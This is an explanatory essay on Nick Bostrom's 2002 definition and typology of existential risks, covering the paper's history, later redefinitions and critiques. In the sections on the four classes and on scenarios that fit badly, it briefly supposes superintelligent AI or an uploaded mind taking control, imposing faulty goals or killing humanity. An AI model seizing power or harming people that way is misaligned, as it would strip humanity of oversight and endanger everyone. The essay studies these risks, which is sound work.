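# Bostrom's 2002 definition and typology of existential risks

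## The 2002 paper and the ideas it assumes

An existential risk is one whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term that meaning in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*. In it he defines the category, sorts possible disasters into four classes, estimates their total probability and offers some policy advice. He seems to have written for readers who already knew a good deal of futurist vocabulary. He uses "superintelligence" without explaining it, and he explains "posthumanity", a word on which three of the four classes depend, in a footnote.

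### From a talk to a journal article

In the spring of 2001 Bostrom was a lecturer at Yale. His *Curriculum Vitae* shows studies in philosophy, physics, mathematical logic, artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience, and a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000. On the weekend of 20 to 22 April he spoke in Palo Alto, California, at the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates Gathering. The engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded Foresight in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom later directed, lists the talk as *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong*.

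These gatherings were informal. The Foresight Institute's programme for that weekend listed a talk by Drexler, "The Big Picture", at the start of both days, followed by discussion in groups of at most ten people, and special interest group meetings in the evening. Bostrom gave his talk at a special interest group meeting. The institute promised a "Nanoschmoozathon" for 200 people in its invitation to the 2002 gathering, *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play*.

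Three weeks after the talk, on 12 May, Bostrom (2001) told a mailing list that a presentable version of *Existential Risks* was online as a web page and a Word file. In a notice on Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he called it a "beefed-up version" of the talk, asked for comments and wondered whether it could grow into a white paper for the institute. He planned to give the paper again in June at a European transhumanism conference in Berlin. Frank Prengel (2001) had already circulated an abstract for that talk in *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*, on the last day of the Palo Alto meeting.

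Bostrom kept revising the text, and anonymous referees sent comments. In the abstract of the May draft, he named only two dangers, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In the published abstract, he put nuclear holocaust before them as an example of a threat people already knew. He had also written that governments should spend more of their defence budgets on things like disease monitoring and civil defence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he added in a footnote that American priorities had moved in that direction, but not yet far enough.

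On 8 March 2002 the philosopher Mark Walker, editor of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, announced the paper in *New Issues of JET* (2002) as the journal's volume 9. Bostrom moved to Oxford the following year, so the copy on his website has an Oxford affiliation, while the journal's copy has the Yale address.

### The journal and the circle around it

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had started the journal in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, according to the *Journal History* of what is now the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The World Transhumanist Association, which they had also founded, published it. Transhumanists want people to be able to use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. In *Transhumanist Values*, an essay he was drafting at the time, Bostrom describes human nature as "a work-in-progress" that people can learn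 to reshape. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he recalls that the association aimed for a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier groups.

Bostrom was the journal's first editor. The economist Robin Hanson succeeded him, and Walker took over in early 2001. In *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism* (2001), Walker promised to hold each paper to the usual standards of its discipline, so a paper on law would have to meet the standards of a law journal. That July he announced the journal's new name. When someone on the mailing list praised the change, Walker (2001) explained that he had tried the word "transhumanism" on academics at a Canadian philosophy congress, and it was "a real conversation stopper". The new name was one of Bostrom's suggestions.

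The journal that published Bostrom's paper was small. The contents list of the Journal of Evolution and Technology (2003) shows one article in each of the first twelve volumes, and Bostrom's is the one in volume 9. Oxford University's archive lists *Existential risks* as peer reviewed. Russell Blackford (2014), a later editor, describes in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* reviewing standards similar to those of established journals and a willingness to print work that those journals might find too radical or speculative.

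The acknowledgments show who was discussing these subjects with Bostrom in 2001. He thanks Hanson, who had written about uploaded minds and races to colonize space, and Robert Freitas, who had studied the medical uses of nanotechnology and the damage that self-replicating machines could do to the biosphere. He also thanks Mark Gubrud, who had written on nanotechnology and international security, and John Leslie, the philosopher whose 1996 book on human extinction Bostrom cites throughout. Bostrom mentions conversations with the moral philosopher Peter Singer, the philosopher Keith DeRose, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who in 2000 had urged researchers to give up work on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetics because of the dangers.

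### How the paper is laid out

The paper has nine sections, an appendix, 26 notes and 104 references. In section 1 Bostrom draws a grid with the scope of a risk on one axis (personal, local or global) and its intensity on the other (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. In section 2 he discusses why such risks are new and why habits formed by ordinary disasters may not help with them. In section 3 he divides them into four classes, which he calls bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He took the names partly from the closing lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and partly from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

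Sections 4 to 7 cover the classes one at a time, listing eleven bangs, five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers. Each list includes an entry for something unforeseen, which leaves nineteen named scenarios. Bostrom tried to order each list roughly from more to less probable. He offered the ranking of the bangs as a basis for discussion rather than a firm assertion. It puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and runaway global warming last.

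In section 8, Bostrom describes two ways to estimate the total existential risk. The one he calls direct is to assign a probability to each specific failure and subtract the sum from one, which gives the chance of success. The indirect way starts from general facts about the world, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life. Section 9 has six recommendations, beginning with more research and ending with Maxipok, a rule of thumb for moral action. The appendix outlines, in eleven steps, how competition among future beings could slowly eliminate what people value, a scenario that section 7 only introduces.

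### Concepts the paper takes for granted

Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings, with far greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives, that present humans might one day become. The word does not refer to a world after human extinction. He defines three of the four classes by what happens to the prospect of posthumanity. In a crunch humanity never reaches it, in a shriek humanity reaches only a badly narrowed form of it, and in a whimper a posthuman civilization arises and then loses what was worth having. He defines the fourth class, bangs, by extinction.

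The technology at the top of Bostrom's list of bangs is molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of manufacturing things to atomic precision. Its central device, the assembler, would use a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy to build an object, including its rigid parts. Bostrom expects that a mature form of the technology would also permit robots the size of bacteria that make copies of themselves out of ordinary organic matter. Drexler had set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and more technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). The word "nanotechnology" has since come to cover a research field with billions of dollars in funding, and Bostrom observed in 2005 that little of this work fits what Drexler had in mind. The 2002 paper always uses the word in Drexler's sense.

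Uploading is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In his history of transhumanism Bostrom describes three steps:

1. Scan a particular brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes.
2. Reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, and combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron.
3. Run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

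If this worked, the mind would exist as software, with its memory and personality intact, and could live in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive the transfer. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom assumes that a successful upload keeps the original's consciousness, memories, skills and values. The practical consequences matter more for his scenarios. An upload can run on faster hardware, use more computing resources or have its architecture improved. It can also be copied almost instantly, whereas a human generation takes at least 15 years.

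To find a definition of "superintelligence", a reader has to go back to 1998, when Bostrom was posting sections of a transhumanist *FAQ* to a mailing list. He defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that beats everybody at only one task does not qualify. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and how it would be built, which could be as a conventional AI program, a neural network, a network of computers or a human brain with added circuitry. Several of the 2002 scenarios also draw on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one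 again. Bostrom treats such a sudden runaway as possible but does not assume that it must happen.

The term "singleton" appears only in the appendix. It means a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organization. There can be any amount of variety below that level, including many independent groups and individuals, as long as nothing outside can compete with the whole. Bostrom's two examples are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence. A stable world dictatorship would also fit the definition, since the term describes how power is arranged, regardless of how it is used.

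The paper also assumes the idea of an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only surviving observers are there to collect it. This bias undermines the argument that life on Earth must be hard to destroy because it has lasted for billions of years. Suppose there are a great many Earth-like planets, and natural disasters sterilize either a tenth of them or all but one in a thousand before intelligent life can evolve. In both cases, every observer lives on a planet that escaped, so life's survival on Earth does not show which case is true.

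Bayes' rule shows what this does to the argument. The odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of that observation under each:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | first hypothesis) / P(observation | second hypothesis)

If the observation is "my own planet has escaped so far", its probability is 1 under both hypotheses, so the odds between them do not change. The long record of survival is therefore no reason to prefer the gentler hypothesis. Bostrom notes that this holds only if there are enough planets that some observers would probably exist even under the harsher hypothesis. He also warns that the method is unfinished. Developing it further requires reasoning as though one were a random member of some group of observers, the "reference class", and nobody had settled which observers belong in it.

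The last idea is the distinction between objective and subjective probability. An objective probability is a chance that exists whatever anyone believes, while a subjective probability is a degree of belief, given what someone knows. When Bostrom speaks of the probability of a risk, he means the best current subjective estimate, so a risk can disappear when people learn more. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945. Some people involved were concerned that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, so the objective chance was zero. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not yet rule out that outcome, and people can only decide based on what they know at the time.

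He adds in a note that, for other subjects, one could define the "best current estimate" by the odds in a betting market. That definition would not work here, because people would have no reason to bet on human extinction if they could never collect the winnings.

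## The definition of existential risk and its later revisions

Bostrom sorts risks in a grid by scope, the number of people at risk, and intensity, how badly each of them would suffer. He gives an example for five of the six cells and marks the sixth, existential risk, with an X.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
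| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers the annihilation of intelligent life, which corresponds to a person's death, and the permanent loss of its potential, which corresponds to a life sentence. The definition applies to humanity a distinction between endurable and terminal disasters. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with the damage, while a terminal disaster annihilates its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of the sort of life they want. Besides death, Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for an individual, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people.

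### Reading the definition closely

Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than the human species. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he revised the scheme, he justified this choice by arguing that the biological boundary of a species has no special connection with what is valuable. He wrote that it might be a very good thing if people's descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans. By "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

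Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" creates a difficulty because it could include a machine. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone among the ways such life could go extinct, but the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) adds the word "sentient", so that a machine without feelings would not count as a survivor. She notes that even then the outcome need not be a catastrophe if the machine went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

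The word "permanently" excludes most disasters in history. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years or a world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, for the same reason. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events could still be terminal for persecuted peoples or the cities under attack.

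He puts no number on "drastically". Nor does he define "potential" in 2002, though his classes show that he measures it by the prospect of posthumanity. The standard of comparison is therefore a possible future, and a disaster need not make anything worse than it is today. One of his scenarios is "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world turns out to be so difficult that nobody ever takes it. People might live comfortably until the Earth became uninhabitable, and this would still be an existential disaster. (It is an odd example. If the step is truly impossible, humanity has not lost any potential that it ever had.)

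Under Bostrom's definition, an existential disaster can also occur without killing anyone. He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and prevents revolt through surveillance or mind control. If its government held development below the posthuman level forever, humanity would lose most of what it could have become, even if all the movement's subjects died of old age.

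Under the 2002 definition, what counts as an existential risk depends on judgments about what is good. Bostrom observes that the definition assumes being alive is no worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that non-existence is better, a collective decision to die out would not be a disaster. Bostrom also considers what follows if "desirable" means desirable for the people alive now. A smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would then be a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would die before it came unless lifespans became much longer or cryonic preservation succeeded. He leaves the meaning of "desirable" unresolved.

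### The "mere ripples" passage

Just after the definition in the 2002 paper, Bostrom explains why experience of ordinary disasters is a poor guide to existential ones. He lists disasters that have shaped people's attitudes to risk, including Chernobyl, Bhopal, the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. In the paper's most disputed sentence, he writes that, tragic as these were for the people immediately affected, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In his view, they had made little difference to how much people have suffered or enjoyed life overall, and had not settled humanity's long-term future.

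The philosopher Émile Torres used the phrase in the title of a critique, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* Torres argues that longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, belittles atrocities and makes people indifferent to any catastrophe that humanity would survive. Torres also cites a later essay in which Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

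Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres had left out the next sentence of that essay, in which Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps regard both kinds of event as unimaginably bad. In *A harmful idea*, Torres reprinted Balwit's whole reply with corrections inserted and said that it got "almost everything wrong". In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argued that they do not apply to newer statements of the idea, above all one by the philosopher Toby Ord. The phrase was well enough known by the time of Beard and Torres (2024) for them to call their history of the field *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

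Balwit's point weakens the charge of indifference, as does the 2002 paper itself, in which Bostrom calls a ten-year Reich and a conventional world war "extremely horrible events". His sentence about ripples is still hard to defend as written. In 2013 Bostrom returned to the subject with a graph of world population over the previous century, on which the Spanish flu, the world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible, but population does not measure how much people suffered. The claim about humanity's long-term fate is also doubtful for the Second World War, because that war produced the atomic bomb, whose first test Bostrom himself treats as the first man-made existential risk.

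The definition does not depend on that sentence, however. Someone can believe both that the Holocaust was among the worst things people have ever done and that humanity as a whole could recover from it. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that existential catastrophes are especially bad because they destroy the future, and that a sharp drop on a population graph would not capture this.

### The 2013 wording and its wider grid

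In the revised definition, an existential risk threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2002 Bostrom had to explain separately that running out of usable energy in the distant future would not be an existential disaster. The word "premature" now excludes that case, provided that humanity has by then realized a good part of its potential. He calls such endings "existential successes".

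The word "desirable" adds to the definition a value judgment that in 2002 appeared only in Bostrom's description of the classes. Development alone is not enough. Bostrom gives the example of a future in which machines replace people and become very rich and capable but lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. He also rebuilt the classes around technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Maturity means coming close to the most that could feasibly be achieved, so a limit that no civilization could ever pass no longer counts as a failure. This removes the oddity in "technological arrest".

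Another flaw in the old grid is that it places ageing in the cell marked X. Ageing is global because it affects every human being, and terminal because it kills those who live long enough. Yet it does not threaten humanity with extinction, because new generations replace the old. Torres uses this case in *A New Typology of Risks*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Torres separates scope in space from scope in time and classes ageing as "global-terminal-generational" because it strikes every individual in a population, but the population itself does not grow old and die.

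In his 2013 grid, Bostrom also adds two levels of scope above the global one. A trans-generational risk affects humanity for numerous generations, and a pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations. He renames intensity "severity", replaces "terminal" with "crushing", and adds a column for harms that people would barely notice.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
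|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

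Ageing now has its own cell, below existential risk, and the ten-year Reich has an obvious place as a short-lived global tyranny. Bostrom mentions that the grid could be extended in both scope and severity, but he does not pursue either extension. A risk of cosmic scope would also destroy the chance of intelligent life arising elsewhere in the part of the universe that events here can affect. A risk of "hellish" severity would leave people in a condition much worse than death.

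### From potential to expected value

Even with the new wording, it is unclear how to treat a disaster that leaves a small chance of recovery. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates the problem with two stories about a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth. In one, mass surveillance makes escape impossible, and thousands of years later a supervolcano kills everyone. Under Bostrom's definition, the existential catastrophe is the regime's takeover, which is correct because the takeover did most of the damage. If only extinction counted, the catastrophe would be the eruption.

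In the other story, humanity has a slight chance of eventually escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people concerned about existential risk want to prevent. If it is one, and humanity does later escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

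Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100, every other future is worth 0, and humanity starts with an 80% chance of flourishing. A regime then takes over, and there is a 1% chance that humanity escapes it and regains that 80% chance.

expected value before the takeover = 0.80 × 100 = 80

expected value after the takeover = 0.01 × 80 = 0.8

The takeover has destroyed 99% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens next. If the last hope of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 0.8 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because it removes all that was left. If humanity escapes, expected value rises from 0.8 back to 80. They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and the chance of one "existential hope".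 The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe.

A drawback of this definition is that applying it requires probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, and they reply that "potential" already required similar assumptions. They also recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term is sufficient, because everyone understands it.

Five years later, Ord (2020) went back to the language of potential in *The Precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This is much easier to remember than either of Bostrom's versions, and it has no separate clause for extinction, since extinction destroys potential too. Ord describes the loss as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form. Ord does not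 mean "humanity" to exclude animals, the environment or whatever might succeed *Homo sapiens*, as the post *Are existential risks just about humanity* records.

What the short definition gains in clarity it loses in precision, because everything now depends on the meaning of "potential". Greaves tries three readings:

1. Potential could be the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, and a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would leave the best possible future intact.
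2. It could be the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Many scenarios are catastrophic because people will not or cannot act well, and this reading would leave those out.
3. It could simply be expected value. Greaves prefers this reading, and it makes Ord's definition equivalent to the one from 2015.

She then repairs the expected-value definition in several places. "A large fraction" needs something to be a fraction of, and she uses the amount that humanity's immediate and painless extinction would destroy. An event is an existential catastrophe if

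(E − E after the event) / (E − E after extinction) > α

where E is the expected value of the future as things stand and α is some large fraction. She suggests 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. To see why the denominator matters, suppose that distant aliens whom nobody will ever meet add 1,000 units of value to every future in the earlier example. Measured against the whole universe, the dictatorship destroys 79.2 units out of 1,080, or about 7%. Measured against what extinction would destroy, it still destroys 79.2 out of 80.

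Greaves also distinguishes causing a catastrophe from revealing one. If a dictatorship secretly made itself impossible to overthrow and its subjects found out years later, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, but the discovery itself would do no harm. She therefore judges an event by how the future would go if it happened, ignoring what it would reveal about the past. She also restores Bostrom's requirement of permanence. Without it, a sadist might cause an existential catastrophe by creating an astronomical number of tortured people for one century, even if life then returned to normal. She considers that case unrealistic and would rather keep the term for the dangers people actually face.

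Greaves's definition is the most exact of these and the hardest to use, because whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on who is judging and what evidence they have at the time. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, their expectations are already lower by 2023, so judged from that date it causes no further loss. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the probabilities that held before it happened. The benchmark also works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. For anyone who thinks it would be neutral or good, the denominator is zero or negative, and Greaves accepts that they would need a different benchmark.

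### Whose values the definition contains

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to all of these definitions. They argue that Bostrom's versions, and the later ones based on potential or expected value, belong to a "techno-utopian approach" that draws on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims at the greatest possible sum of well-being and treats the creation of happy people as a gain like any other. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should determine some choices.

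Cremer and Kemp's best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's typology, this is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that unintuitive, and they doubt that the values behind it are common. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct. But they worry that researchers rely on the values of a few when advising governments on matters that affect everyone, and they want to separate the study of how humanity might end from the question of which futures are best.

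They overstate when they write that in Bostrom's typology anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" is a failure. In the 2013 article, a mature civilization only has to be able to use its technologies, and a flawed future is one that realizes a small part of the value that was possible. The billion-year society is still a fair example, because Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation covers any humanity that survives without reaching technological maturity, however well its people live.

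Bostrom had agreed in 2013 that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept. He compares it to "democracy", since nobody needs a moral theory to see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but harder cases may call for one. His main argument uses a simplified theory that adds up the value of lives, but he maintains that other outlooks also favour reducing existential risk. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, bases ethics about the future on commitment to a shared human project, which an existential catastrophe would end or shrink. People may also have a duty to hand on what their ancestors left them, and most of the world's population might choose to reduce the risk after informed deliberation. Since nobody can be sure what is ultimately valuable, there is also reason to preserve humanity's ability to find out and act on the answer. Bostrom adds that existential catastrophes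 are not bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

These arguments support some parts of the definition better than others. A duty to pass on civilization is a good reason to prevent extinction or a permanent tyranny. But a peaceful society that kept its libraries and institutions for a billion years would fulfil that duty even if its technology never advanced. Calling this lack of progress a catastrophe comparable in seriousness to extinction requires something closer to the theory that adds up lives, or the argument from uncertainty, which would favour a society better able to learn and change course.

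### Extinction alone, or several endpoints

One response to these difficulties is to divide the category. Torres, posting online as philosophytorres, proposed keeping "existential risks" for the extinction half of Bostrom's original definition and calling the other half "stagnation risks". Torres argued that the two have different implications for the study of people who might cause a disaster. "Stagnation" poorly describes some of the cases it would have to cover, such as a technologically advanced future under a single selfish ruler. Torres also considered the names "population risks" and "quality risks", but was unsure whether "quality" and "stagnation" would cover the same cases.

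Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, go further and propose understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction. They found that both sides of the public AI debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" almost interchangeably, and that extinction is usually the worst outcome either side discusses. A narrower term would suit that debate and avoid the argument about whether a stable low-technology society is a disaster. But it would also bring back the problem of the totalitarian regime and the supervolcano, because a permanent tyranny would not count as an existential catastrophe until humanity went extinct.

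Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the broad category but divide it into separate endpoints. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. The endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. A global disaster could destroy every government on Earth and still leave survivors who could rebuild.

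Sienicki and Sienicki also write that a low chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible, a distinction the expected-value definitions do not make clearly. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the regime with a 1% chance of escape is an existential catastrophe on the day it takes power. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the 1% expresses uncertainty about which future will follow, and the endpoint is reached only if the loss is in fact permanent. Their list also does not obviously include the society that lives well for a billion years without new technology, as long as its people still govern themselves.

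## Four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's definition covers outcomes as different as a lifeless planet and a comfortable society that never develops advanced technology. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom divides them into four classes:

- **Bang:** Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, either by accident or because someone deliberately causes it.
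- **Crunch:** human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- **Shriek:** humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilization arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses all or nearly all of what people value.

Three questions are enough to sort most scenarios:

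1. Does intelligent life survive? If it dies out suddenly, the outcome is a bang.
2. If it survives, does it ever reach posthumanity? If not, the outcome is a crunch.
3. If it does reach posthumanity, is the result narrow from the start, or does it begin well and decay? The first is a shriek and the second a whimper.

The classes describe outcomes rather than causes, so one cause can lead to several of them. Bostrom lists nuclear war as a bang, but it would be a crunch if some people survived and their descendants never rebuilt an advanced civilization. A world government could cause a crunch by stopping technological progress forever, or a shriek by allowing a posthuman world with only a few of the good things such a world could contain.

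Human beings are still alive in a crunch and may be in a shriek. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, says more generally that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It is not sufficient because other beings might carry on whatever makes humanity's future valuable.

### Where the names come from

The last line of Eliot's "The Hollow Men" (1925), "Not with a bang but a whimper", contains two of the names. All four are in the title of Earman's book *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995). It has nothing to do with human extinction. In a review, the philosopher Craig Callender (1998) describes it as a study of the strange things that general relativity permits, such as time travel and singularities, where spacetime itself breaks down. Physicists had been borrowing from Eliot for some time. Ellis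 and King (1974) called a paper on cosmology *Was the big bang a whimper?*

Bostrom used the words without their physics meanings. "Bang" suggests something sudden and "whimper" something slow, but "shriek" does not suggest a future that is too narrow, so readers have to remember its meaning.

### The 23 entries

The table gives every entry in the paper's order.

| Class | Entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
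| Bang | 1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone releases self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere |
| Bang | 2. Nuclear holocaust | An all-out war kills everyone, directly or through its after-effects |
| Bang | 3. Shutdown of a simulation | The world is a computer simulation, and it stops running |
| Bang | 4. Badly programmed superintelligence | A machine with mistaken goals kills everyone |
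| Bang | 5. Genetically engineered biological agent | Someone makes a doomsday virus |
| Bang | 6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | Self-replicating robots escape by mistake |
| Bang | 7. Something unforeseen | Catch-all |
| Bang | 8. Physics disasters | A particle accelerator experiment destroys the Earth |
| Bang | 9. Naturally occurring disease | A pandemic leaves no survivors |
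| Bang | 10. Asteroid or comet impact | A body probably more than 1 km across hits the Earth |
| Bang | 11. Runaway global warming | Warming reinforces itself, as it may have done on Venus |
| Crunch | 1. Resource depletion or ecological destruction | After a collapse, survivors lack the resources to rebuild |
| Crunch | 2. Misguided world government or other static society | A stable social order stops technological progress |
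| Crunch | 3. "Dysgenic" pressures | Natural selection favours fertility over intellectual ability |
| Crunch | 4. Technological arrest | The step to posthumanity proves too difficult |
| Crunch | 5. Something unforeseen | Catch-all |
| Shriek | 1. Take-over by a transcending upload | One uploaded mind makes itself vastly more intelligent and imposes its preferences |
| Shriek | 2. Flawed superintelligence | A machine takes over and carries out faulty goals |
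| Shriek | 3. Repressive totalitarian global regime | An intolerant government permits little of what a posthuman world could offer |
| Shriek | 4. Something unforeseen | Catch-all |
| Whimper | 1. Erosion of potential or core values by evolution | Competition gradually eliminates what people value |
| Whimper | 2. Killed by an extraterrestrial civilization | Aliens slowly conquer or destroy a vast posthuman civilization |
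| Whimper | 3. Something unforeseen | Catch-all |

Bostrom lists the bangs in rough order of how likely each is to cause extinction, rather than how likely it is to happen. Natural disease can rank below gray goo, even though pandemics are common, because every pandemic so far has left survivors. Taken at face value, the position of "something unforeseen" means that Bostrom thought a danger nobody had yet imagined was more likely to end intelligent life than an asteroid, a natural pandemic or runaway warming.

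The other three lists end with the catch-all, perhaps only by custom, and their order seems looser. For example, "dysgenic" pressures come before technological arrest, although Bostrom writes that human genetic evolution is much too slow to have a significant effect before other developments overtake it.

He also names hazards that he left off the list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. They include supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, loss of biodiversity, air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility. In a note to the shrieks he dismisses a common plot in the mass media, a conventional war in which robots of roughly human ability exterminate humanity. (The note is in an odd place, since extermination would be a bang.)

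Bostrom gives no numerical probability for any class, but he indicates how much attention each one deserves. He considers a crunch much less probable than a bang and thinks crunches should not dominate people's thinking unless economic and technological development slows substantially. He says shrieks have "substantial probability" and belong in strategic planning. Among the whimpers, he considers evolutionary erosion a serious concern for long-term strategy, because choices made fairly soon may start a process that nobody can stop later. He leaves hostile aliens to future generations, since people today can do nothing about them. He does not say whether bangs are more likely than shrieks or whimpers.

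### Scenarios that fit badly

A badly designed superintelligence appears on two of the lists. As a bang, it is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. As a shriek, it takes control and shapes a posthuman world according to its faulty goals. In a note to the crunches, Bostrom also mentions a superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He questions whether this could count as a "whimper", because the machine would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity. Otherwise, the outcome would be a shriek.

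Bostrom almost certainly meant "crunch" in the note, though the journal's version and the copy on his website both have "whimper". The note belongs to the last entry in the crunch list, and people who stay alive but never become posthuman fit the definition of a crunch exactly.

The slip is harmless, but the reasoning in the note creates a problem for the list of bangs. If a superintelligence can itself be a form of posthumanity, then a machine that killed everyone and rebuilt the solar system would leave behind a posthuman world, though a dismally narrow one, and the outcome would be a shriek. It is a bang only if "Earth-originating intelligent life" excludes the machine. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the extinction of biological humans as existential on the explicit assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects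 would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

Bostrom's four classes do not cover a slow extinction before posthumanity. Suppose human fertility declined over a thousand years until nobody was left. This would be an existential disaster under his definition, but it would be too slow to be a bang, and it would not be a crunch because human life would not continue. It could not be a shriek or a whimper because nobody would have become posthuman. Bostrom left loss of fertility off the list of bangs because it seemed unlikely, not because it was slow, so he may not have noticed the gap.

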